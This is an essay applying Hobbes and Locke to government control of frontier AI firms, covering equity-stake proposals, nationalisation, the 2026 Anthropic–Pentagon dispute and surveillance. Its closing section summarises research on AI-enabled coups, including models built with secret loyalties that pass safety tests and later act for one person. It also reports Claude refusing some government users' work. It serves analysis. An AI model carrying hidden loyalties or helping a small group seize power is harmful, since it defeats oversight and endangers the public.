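President Trump said on 5 June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Two weeks later the White House had not said how much it wanted or what it would do with the shares, Fortune (2026) reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then suggested that each leading AI company give five per cent of its stock to the public, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). A five per cent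 holding would bring the government income and perhaps some influence, but the other shareholders could outvote it on every decision.

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for public ownership of half the stock goes much further. According to Roll Call (2026), his bill would make AI companies with annual sales above $200 million pay a one-time tax in shares to a fund that his office values at $7 trillion. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the wealth should benefit humanity because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge. This argument is about fairness and would apply equally to a company that posed no threat to anyone.

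The bill would also give the government equal representation on each board and a power to block harmful decisions, according to The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity*. The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026) reports that an independent commission of seven members would own the voting shares. With half a board, the government could stop a company from acting but could not make it act, and the commission might block something that the president wanted. A Hobbesian would probably find this worse than either private ownership with a strict licence or outright state ownership, because it divides final authority between two parties that can each block the other.

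A later Congress could abolish the fund or sell its shares, as Hobbes expected rulers to do with public land. If the government keeps the shares and pays every citizen dividends from AI profits, it has a reason not to shut down a dangerous but profitable company. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns of perverse incentives if the government enters the boardroom, and this seems a serious one. The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Fortune found that it had no cosponsors.

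Full nationalisation would give the state both ownership and management. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose splitting each company in two. Its researchers would work in something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and local or regional bodies would run its computing as a public utility. They argue that models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while open-source and Chinese rivals give away models that are nearly as good. Their proposal applies only if investors abandon the companies, and Anthropic's plans to sell shares suggest that it did not expect this to happen.

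Their economic argument weakens the Hobbesian one. If the best models are close to interchangeable, as they claim, the state can replace any company that refuses to serve it, so it does not need to own one.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, comes closer to Hobbes when he calls nationalisation "a sovereignty question". He wants to use the Defense Production Act to take the firms from their owners without compensation. Hobbes would have accepted the state's right to do this, but American courts probably would not. The Act mainly lets the government place orders with companies, and the Takings Clause would still require payment for a seizure. Ackerman also objects to a bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people,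 which is unfair because other laws would still apply to smaller harms. But a Hobbesian would share his unease at a company helping to draft its own limits.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects state ownership in every form. He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that if the state owned AI companies, officials would have to pick the winning firms and technical methods. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Hobbes could accept much of this, because he thought a sovereign draws his strength from vigorous subjects. But Thierer's argument is about how well AI companies would perform under state ownership, so it does not settle what the state should do about a company that performs very well and will not obey.

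If the state owned a company outright, officials would make the final decisions, and a later government could sell it. To enforce those decisions, officials would have to give orders to employees who are free to resign. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would cut the highest salaries to civil-service levels and let anyone dissatisfied leave, so the state might lose a laboratory's best researchers when it took over.

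### Control by degrees

Thierer calls equity stakes and profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation. Some AI policy researchers use the term more broadly, for a forecast that the US government will tighten its control step by step as AI becomes more important to national security. The government might begin with reporting rules and officials stationed inside companies, then require security clearances for engineers, then demand seats on boards or permits for computing power. In this forecast, full state ownership would be a last resort, because the industry is too large and too entangled with companies such as Google and Microsoft to take over easily, and a combination of smaller measures would usually give the government what it wants.

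The events of 2026 support the forecast only in part. The government sought several kinds of control without taking over a company, but it did not move steadily from weaker to stronger ones. The president talked about owning shares in AI companies in the same week that he signed an order making pre-release review voluntary. The term "soft nationalisation" is also so broad that the forecast is hard to prove wrong. If it covers ordinary contracts and safety inspections, it applies to most of American industry.

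The forecast is more useful as a warning about how control accumulates. Each step may leave the company nominally private, but together they could give officials the final decision on whom it hires, what it trains and which customers it serves, so that the state would have absorbed it in all but name. Hobbes's insistence on open letters has some value here, because a single public charter would show everyone how much control the state had taken, which a dozen separate agreements might hide.

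### When obedience would be enough

A Hobbesian could accept private ownership of a frontier developer if the state could find out what the company was doing and give it orders it had to obey. But Hobbes's ultimate punishment for a disobedient company is to dissolve it, and that threat works only if the state can manage without the company. A government that relied on one developer's models to defend its networks could not withdraw the developer's licence without losing that defence, and the company would know this.

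Even then the government would have other penalties. It could fine the company, prosecute its directors or force it to hand over the models it already had. These would probably be enough for a company that disputed an order but obeyed once it lost in court, but they would not be enough for one that hid its work, ignored the courts or let its service fail whenever it disliked a command. If no rival could replace such a company, the state would have to put its own people in charge, and a Hobbesian would then favour absorption. Controlling the board would be enough for that, so the government would still have no Hobbesian reason to own most of the stock.

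James I reached roughly this point with the Virginia Company, but he had the advantage that the land and the planters were still in Virginia after the crown dissolved the company. A government that seized an AI company would get its models and computers, but it could lose the people who knew how to build the next model.

The American government had not reached that point by December 2026, since no AI company had defied a binding order. Congress had passed none of the bills that would give a regulator the final decision on releasing a model. The state had hardly tried to make its AI companies obey by law, though a Hobbesian could fairly complain that they did not yet obey it.

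## What did the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

The dispute over the military's use of Claude was the closest thing in 2026 to a test of whether an AI developer can refuse the American state. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputed. The Pentagon appears in the court papers as the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

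### From contract to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military users do more than the public, including offensive cyber operations. But its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets with no human involved. No official described these limits as a security risk at the time.

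In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and officials asked the company to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei then spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance lawmakers had not foreseen. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can piece them together, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule out mass surveillance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

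Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had meanwhile ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI. On 24 February 2026 he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none would ever hold a veto over it. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act.

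### The designation

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The technology analyst Ben Thompson observed in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that this ban would have devastated Anthropic, because it rents computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all Pentagon contractors. The same evening OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified systems.

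Michael set out the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced it. He wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto", that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also warned that it might disable or alter Claude during the fighting. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

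In April the White House was discussing with Anthropic how the government could use Mythos. It is hard to believe that officials would have asked Anthropic for a more powerful product if they truly feared sabotage by the company.

### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the supply of AI during a military conflict.

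Lin's final ruling concerned a 2010 law that applies when an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military computer system. Lin held that Congress meant covert tampering, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The law also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he had merely asserted that none was available.

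By then the government no longer disputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, or that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model, which many software suppliers could also do. Lin concluded that officials had singled out Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that this was unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. She also found that they should have given the company notice and a chance to reply before blacklisting it.

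Part of Lin's reasoning bears directly on Hobbes because it separates the government's power as a sovereign from its power as a customer. A government that ends a contract is acting as a customer, and American courts give it some latitude in how it treats critics it does business with. But Trump and Hegseth had shut Anthropic out of all federal work and told other businesses to shun it, which Lin called an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power". She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

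The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information system to disrupt or manipulate its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied partly on Anthropic's own account of its product. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had more than once refused work for government users. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would do what it needed.

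The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more AI regulation, and that the Pentagon had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation a spectacular overreach, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

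The incidents behind the Pentagon's doubts look minor. Lin described one in which the commercial version of Claude refused some of a public health agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The disputed operation was probably the American raid that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Semafor reported that an Anthropic official had discussed the raid with an executive at Palantir, a software contractor, and that the executive thought the official disapproved. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. These incidents are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything, but they give a buyer some reason to wonder whether the product will always follow instructions.

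It is disputed whether the 2018 law covers that kind of doubt. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress had itself described the threats it meant.

The government had told the appeals court that the two designations were separate acts under separate laws, as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported. This partly explains how both rulings could stand. But the judges also disagreed about motive. Lin thought the government was punishing speech, while the majority thought it was rejecting a contract term. They may have disagreed partly because Lin was also judging the two angry social media posts in which Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of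 its systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but they do not let the government order other businesses to avoid Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

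### No rival power

Thompson's essay is among the closest to Hobbes of those the dispute prompted. He begins by calling international law fake because nobody can enforce it against a strong state. He then argues that a state's freedom to act depends on who has certain weapons. The United States can bomb Iran, but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Amodei himself had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson says, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the American military, and no state can tolerate "an independent power structure" that claims to be free of its control. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position and let Congress and the president decide how its models are used, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

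Thompson admits that the models of early 2026 did not rival the military, so his argument depends on what later models will be able to do. It resembles the reasoning of Hobbes's farmer, who strikes first because no authority rules both him and his neighbours. But a government has authority over the companies in its territory, so it has much less need to destroy a company because of the power it might gain.

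Thompson's two options also leave out a third, which he mentions earlier in the same essay. He allows that the stand-off may have been ending as it should, with the Pentagon replacing Claude. If the Pentagon can replace Claude, the state does not have to break the company or make it submit.

The economics writer Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, sided with Thompson in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argues that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force, because a government that a private militia could defeat could no longer make laws or protect anyone. Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. The owner of a single nuclear bomb could destroy any city, even without being able to defeat the army. Many people in the AI industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, so Smith thinks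 a company that demands full control of it is in effect asking to own one.

Smith also imagines that only Anthropic builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and that the AI stays obedient. Amodei would then be "Emperor of Earth", whether or not he wanted to be. If several companies each built one, their heads would rule as warlords. Smith concludes that AI companies must either try to overthrow the state or submit to it.

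Smith's phrase about a monopoly on force recalls the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly on the *legitimate* use of force. Smith leaves out "legitimate" and so skips the question of what entitles a government to that monopoly, which Hobbes wrote much of *Leviathan* to answer.

If frontier AI were like a nuclear bomb, the designation would also have been a strange response to Anthropic. It stopped the Pentagon from using the company's models, but let the company keep them and train stronger ones. No government would respond to a privately owned nuclear bomb by refusing to buy it. Smith's analogy supports rules about who may build and use such models better than it supports the designation. He also asks why governments do not regulate AI agents as weapons, since an angry teenager might one day use one to obtain a lethal virus.

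Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, predicted that the government would nationalise the industry if Silicon Valley took white-collar jobs and also refused to serve the military. Smith reads this as a point about power, but Karp seems mainly to be forecasting public anger. Voters might well turn against AI companies that threatened their jobs, even if those companies were no threat to the state. Karp also had a commercial interest in the dispute, because the Pentagon used Claude partly through Palantir's software.

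### Who elected Amodei?

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, made an argument that Thompson carefully distinguished from his own. Luckey asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He pointed out that someone has to interpret even a modest limit. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone has to decide whether protecting a ship during an attack counts as defence. Luckey wants voters to be able to remove that person.

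This argument does not depend on how powerful AI is. It would apply equally to a company that sold the army lorries on condition that the army never drove them into a certain country. Hobbes would have agreed that every limit needs a judge, since he used that point to argue against limiting the sovereign, but he would not have cared whether the judge was elected.

Luckey's argument shows why officials should decide how the army fights, but not that a company must help with whatever they decide. Americans elect a president to command the armed forces, and Congress to make laws that bind everyone else. No law required Anthropic to sell Claude for surveillance, so Amodei was not overruling the voters' representatives when he declined. The Pentagon had also accepted both limits for two years, under presidents of both parties. Luckey's supporters could reply that all the AI companies might refuse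 together, but OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon suggests this had not yet happened.

### Cancel the contract

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI developers as whole companies, gave perhaps the best-known reply to the government in an essay called "Clawed", which Smith quotes at length. He later joined a court brief supporting Anthropic, though he thinks its limits were closer to policy than to technical advice and that the military probably should not accept such terms. But both the Biden and Trump administrations had accepted them. Ball argues that the rational response was to cancel the contract and say publicly why. Instead the government threatened Anthropic with a designation meant for companies like Huawei that are controlled by foreign adversaries. He believes the government was telling every investor and company in America to do business on its terms or lose their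 business, and that private property cannot survive such a threat.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, defends the Pentagon's concern in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces real uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Cancelling one contract would also not have removed Claude from products that other contractors supply, which is a fair reason for an order that covers subcontractors. But Lin noted that Michael's memo did not mention that reason and that ordinary procurement rules already offer ways to exclude a subcontractor. Nor can that reason justify Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, which the government eventually conceded it had no legal authority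 to impose.

Ball's warning about private property now looks somewhat too gloomy. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a government contract. But Lin blocked the measures within a month, and by November the company was preparing to sell shares at a much higher valuation. Its recovery depended on a court order, though, and a smaller company might not have survived long enough to get one.

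Hobbes would not have accepted Ball's appeal to property, since he thought that owners have no rights against the sovereign. But his account of punishment supports a different objection to what the government did. In chapter 28 of *Leviathan*, he says that a penalty counts as punishment only if a public authority has first judged that the person broke a law. Without that judgment, he calls it "a hostile act". When Hegseth announced the penalty against Anthropic, nobody had found that the company broke any law. Hobbes allows a state to use hostility against its enemies, including subjects who rebel, but Anthropic was not rebelling when it offered to help the Pentagon switch to a competitor.

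Hobbes would have allowed the lawsuits too. In chapter 21 he says that a subject may sue the sovereign, before judges the sovereign has appointed, over a debt, a service or a penalty that rests on an existing law. A sovereign who cites a law claims only what that law gives him, but if he claims something by his own power, no lawsuit is possible. Because Hegseth cited two laws, a Hobbesian could accept a judge's ruling that he had misapplied one of them. It is less clear whether Hobbes would have let a judge overrule the government on constitutional grounds, because that depends on who is sovereign under the American constitution.

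### A veto, or a refusal to sell?

Most of the evidence contradicts Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic could not monitor how the Pentagon used Claude or switch it off, so only the contract restricted that use. Officials who ignored the contract would have risked a legal dispute and perhaps the loss of future models, but they could have continued the operation.

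The best evidence for Hegseth's accusation is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him that if the Pentagon needed an exception to one of the two limits, it would have to call the company and ask for permission in real time. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since the alternative was no exception. But if a general has to call a company for permission during an attack, the company has a part in the decision. Hobbes would have found that intolerable, and the Pentagon understandably did too.

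Even without such calls, Anthropic was doing slightly more than declining to sell, because it wanted to sell Claude and still restrict how the buyer used it. Software companies commonly set such terms, and customers who dislike them can go elsewhere. The Pentagon could too, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. On balance, Anthropic claimed a say in how the military used its product but no authority over the military itself. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that AI companies were already rivals of the state, and better evidence that the state will use its sovereign power in a quarrel it could have settled as a customer.

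### Is might right?

Within a state, Hobbes bases the ruler's right on the subjects' covenant, even when the ruler came to power by conquest. His view therefore differs from Thompson's statement that "might makes right", although Hobbes did think that sovereigns face one another with no law over them. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, a conqueror gains the right to rule only once the defeated promise to obey him in return for their lives. A captive still in chains has promised nothing, and may justly escape or even kill his master.

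The two views are closer than they seem, because Hobbes counts a promise made in fear of death as binding. He also releases subjects from obedience once the ruler can no longer protect them, so a sovereign without force soon loses the right to rule. But Hobbes does not think force alone gives anyone that right. If a company became stronger than a government that could still protect its citizens, the company would be entitled to rule under "might makes right", but for Hobbes it would still owe the government obedience.

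Hobbes makes one exception, for God, who in chapter 31 rules by irresistible power and needs nobody's consent. He adds that if there had been "any man of power irresistible", there would have been no reason why he should not have ruled by that power alone. People needed a covenant only because no such man existed. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon had such power in 2026. Smith's imagined emperor, who has an obedient superintelligence, might have it, and so might a president who took the superintelligence from him.

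## What do liberals fear from a state that commands frontier AI?

It would hardly matter to the people ruled by Smith's emperor whether he was a chief executive or a president. Liberals, in the older sense of people who think a government must stay within limits, have traditionally worried more about the president, who already controls the army and the prisons. John Locke (1632–1704), an English philosopher a generation younger than Hobbes, set out the classic version of this worry in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He was openly arguing against Sir Robert Filmer, who traced the power of kings back to Adam. But Locke also alludes to "the mighty Leviathan", and his argument applies at least as well to Hobbes.

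### Polecats and lions

Locke thought people leave the state of nature because everyone there judges his own case, usually in his own favour. A government gives them a common judge. But nobody can judge between an absolute prince and his subjects, so Locke concluded that they remain in the state of nature towards each other. He thought the subject was even worse off than a man in the ordinary state of nature, who may at least decide for himself that someone has wronged him and fight back.

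Absolute monarchies have courts to settle quarrels between subjects. Locke compared the monarch who provides them to any owner who stops his working animals from hurting one another because he profits from them. A subject who asks for protection against the ruler himself is told that the question is seditious. In section 93, Locke says this arrangement assumes that people guard against polecats and foxes but "are content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

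In section 137, Locke writes that a man at the mercy of one ruler who commands 100,000 men is much worse off than a man at the mercy of 100,000 separate individuals. Nobody can be sure that the ruler's intentions are better than other people's, but his force is 100,000 times as great. Hobbes gives a reason to agree in chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, where he says that people who each follow their own judgment hinder one another and so reduce their strength "by mutual opposition to nothing".

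Locke's state of nature is calmer than Hobbes's, but he still calls it "full of fears and continual dangers", because it lacks a settled law, an impartial judge and the power to carry out a sentence. He agrees with Hobbes that people have good reason to leave it, but disagrees about whether living under an unlimited ruler is an improvement.

Locke's comparison of one ruler commanding 100,000 men with 100,000 separate men also makes anarchy look a little safer than it is. In a real civil war, men soon gather behind leaders, so the alternative to one ruler with 100,000 men may be ten captains with 10,000 each, all fighting over the same villages. A villager caught between them might reasonably prefer the single ruler.

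### Hobbes's answer

Hobbes had answered this objection at the end of chapter 18, where he says that the worst any government can do "to the people in general" is "scarce sensible" beside the calamities of civil war. He argues that human life always has some inconvenience, and that people blame it on whichever form of government they live under. He compares self-love to a magnifying glass that makes every small tax look like a great grievance. People lack the telescope of moral and political science, he says, which would show them the distant miseries the tax prevents.

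In chapter 19 Hobbes adds that tyranny is not a separate form of government but only a name people give to a monarchy they dislike. He admits that a king may take everything a subject owns to enrich a favourite, and calls this "a great and inevitable inconvenience", but he says that assemblies have more favourites than kings do.

In chapter 20 of Leviathan, Hobbes cites the prophet Samuel, who tells the Israelites that a king will take their sons for his chariots, their daughters for his kitchens and the best of their vineyards. Samuel means this as a warning, but Hobbes reads it as a statement of what kings are entitled to do, and points out that the people asked for a king anyway. He concludes that men may imagine many evils from unlimited power, but that the lack of it leads to perpetual war, which is "much worse". He also thinks limits would not help, since whoever enforced them would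 be the real sovereign. When critics ask where subjects have ever accepted such a sovereign, Hobbes asks which kingdom has long been free of civil war. He adds that even if everyone in the world built houses on sand, it would not follow that they should.

Hobbes ranks two evils and claims that no third choice exists. Locke's limited government would be a third choice, though whether it can work without dividing sovereignty is a separate problem. The ranking can be compared with what states have done since Hobbes wrote.

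Hobbes also says in chapter 20 that no state suffers any great inconvenience except through its subjects' disobedience. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 is a counterexample. It killed tens of millions in a country at peace, largely because peasants handed over the grain officials demanded and local officials reported the harvest figures their superiors wanted. More disobedience would have saved lives. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, though they had not provoked it by rebelling. A Hobbesian could reply that this happened during a war, or that Hobbes meant harm to "the people in general" and not to a minority. On the second reading, his comparison offers little to anyone in the minority.

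Civil wars have also been terrible. The Taiping Rebellion, fought in China from 1850 to 1864, killed perhaps 20 million people or more. The evidence refutes Hobbes's claim that the harms of government are hardly noticeable compared with those of civil war, but it does not show that the absolute ruler Locke feared is always worse, since that depends on the government and the war.

AI could make both evils worse. If ordinary people can use it to make a virus or disable a power grid, each of Locke's 100,000 individuals becomes far more dangerous, and a breakdown of order might kill more people than any past civil war. AI could also make a bad government last longer, and Hobbes ranks the two evils without accounting for how long each lasts. A despotism that lasted more than sixty years would do more total harm than a six-year civil war that did ten times as much damage each year. Tyrannies have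 usually ended because officials changed sides, soldiers refused to shoot or the public rose up. A ruler who could prevent all three might keep power for a very long time.

### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson reject Hobbes's choice between two evils. Robinson told Prospect that the basic problem is how to create a central authority and then how to control it. He and Acemoglu call a state that dominates society, as in China, a "despotic Leviathan", and one that society dominates, as in Yemen or Lebanon, an "absent Leviathan". They argue that liberty needs a "shackled Leviathan" between the two, strong enough to enforce laws while citizens are organised well enough to restrain it.

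Their idea of liberty comes from the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, as an interviewer noted in getAbstract's *The Emergence of Liberty Is Perhaps Even More Surprising than Economic Growth*. Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody is in a position to dominate them, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external obstacles to movement, which would make a subject free, though not in Pettit's sense, if an unlimited ruler left him alone. Much of the liberal fear of an AI-empowered state depends on Pettit's definition, because it concerns what a government could do to people, even if it has not done it yet.

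Acemoglu and Robinson also correct Hobbes's account of life without a state. According to MIT News, they argue that stateless societies often avoid constant violence through strict customs governing how people live, which they call the "cage of norms". A state can free people from the cage by protecting those who break with custom. A review published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticizes their book but counts the cage among the most serious arguments against anarchy.

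A country stays in the corridor only if state and society grow stronger together. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Hobbes would have seen a permanent contest between government and people as the first stage of civil war, but countries such as Switzerland, which have kept up the contest peacefully for generations, are good evidence that he was wrong. The corridor is hard to use for prediction because nobody has agreed on how to measure the strength of a state or a society. Without such a measure, it is easy to conclude that a country was in the corridor just because it turned out to be free.

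### Three routes into government

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect this balance. They define AGI as a system that performs at least as well as nine in ten skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. If governments make the most effective use of it, they may become despotic Leviathans. If it spreads faster among companies, citizens and criminals than within government, the state may become an absent Leviathan, unable to collect taxes or enforce its laws. The outcome depends partly on who adopts AI first, so a state can drift towards either danger without anyone intending it.

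They describe three channels through which AGI could change government. The first is everyday decisions. An AI might replace a human policy analyst, using helpers to read regulations, check court cases and gather data, and leaving an official to approve or reject the result. This could make government fairer. American tax authorities have audited many poor families who claim a credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check. Better software could also check the complicated returns of the rich.

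Human officials have consciences and careers to protect, and a court can punish them. Bullock and colleagues note that nobody can punish an AI in the same sense, and that one model working in many agencies could repeat a harmful decision in all of them. An unjust order now has to pass through many people, some of whom may object, delay or tell a journalist. If software carries it out, the official at the top might be the only person who knows about it.

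The second channel is the structure of government. Offices full of clerks and managers could shrink into what scholars call system-level bureaucracies, in which central software makes routine decisions and few officials meet the public. Bullock and colleagues expect decisions to fall to "very few actors" unless someone deliberately builds in other sources of control, and they consider that concentration incompatible with a free society. This is perhaps their most plausible warning, because it doesn't require a would-be tyrant. Each step could make a public service cheaper and faster, and voters might welcome it.

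The third channel is the public's influence on government. Researchers have experimented with "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could express their political preferences or even vote for them. A good twin might represent a citizen on hundreds of questions that the citizen has no time to study. But whoever controls the twins could alter the views they express, so a government that supplied them could fabricate public demands.

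All three channels depend on how officials use AI, and none requires the state to own an AI company. A government could buy every model it used from private firms and still end up with very few people controlling its agencies.

### When watching becomes cheap

Mass surveillance used to require a huge staff. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees in 1989 for some 16 million people, or one for every 180, and even more informers. Its files filled many kilometres of shelves, more than its officers could have read and compared. AI can read files on that scale. Bullock and colleagues give the example of street cameras. Police now usually examine the recordings after someone reports a crime, but a model could watch every camera all the time.

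Easier monitoring has enlarged governments before. Samuel Hammond, one of the paper's three authors, discusses a study of the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905 in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso compared places that railways and telegraph lines reached at different times. They found that the bureaucracy grew where politicians in the capital could more easily monitor their own officials. The telegraph only slightly improved that monitoring, so the study cannot show how much a government would grow if it could monitor everyone's life. It does suggest that governments have stayed small partly because they could not supervise anything larger.

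AI could also make enforcement stricter, even if no law changes. Many laws are tolerable only because the police ignore small breaches. Bullock and colleagues cite Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. American regulators required a recall in 2022, although human drivers routinely do the same thing. If cameras caught every offence, many harmless people would be caught breaking the law, and officials could choose which of them to pursue. Legislators might respond by repealing bad laws, as Bullock and colleagues hope, but a government that wanted a hold over its critics would have a reason to keep them.

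In the first essay of his series for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond compares AI to cheap X-ray glasses that suddenly let everyone see through walls. He lists ways it can extract information from signals that people did not know they were giving off, such as identifying someone by his walk or working out what he is typing from the sound of the keys. He also claims that it can detect lies from a snapshot of a face with more than 93 per cent accuracy.

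Even at that last figure, a detector can accuse far more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose a government scans ten million people, of whom 1,000 are plotting against it, and the detector is right about 93 per cent of both the guilty and the innocent. It catches 930 plotters, but it also accuses about 700,000 innocent people. A state that had to prove its accusations in court could do very little with such a list, but one that did not care about the innocent could lock up or harass everyone on it. Such errors therefore restrain a lawful government much more than a despotic one.

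Surveillance also undermines the equality on which Hobbes relied, since the weak can threaten the strong only by plotting in secret or joining together. A government that could read messages, recognise faces and detect unusual meetings would make both much harder. Subjects would keep the right to resist that Hobbes allowed them, but they could seldom use it together.

Citizens can also use AI to hide from the state. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race in which people invent false identities and tangled finances while officials try to see through them. They also expect billions of AI agents to produce more activity than anyone can follow. But hiding takes skill and effort, and most people have no reason to think they need to hide until it is too late. The practical limits on surveillance will therefore probably disappear sooner for ordinary citizens than for well-equipped criminals.

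### Coups without soldiers

Liberals also fear that a few people inside a government might seize control of it. Overthrowing a government has always required many people to help or at least stand aside. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that sufficiently advanced AI could remove the need for such cooperation, even in an established democracy.

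They identify three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Someone at an AI company builds secret loyalties into its models, which pass every safety test and then act on his behalf once the army has adopted them.
- A small group keeps the most capable models to itself and uses them for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning until nobody can stop it.

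Loyal AI workforces matter most for Locke's comparison. His ruler commands 100,000 men, and Locke assumed they would obey perfectly. No human army has ever given such obedience, because each man can desert, warn the victims or turn his weapon on the ruler. Replacing the men with machines that obey only the ruler would remove these limits on his power, so AI could make him as dangerous as Locke said he was.

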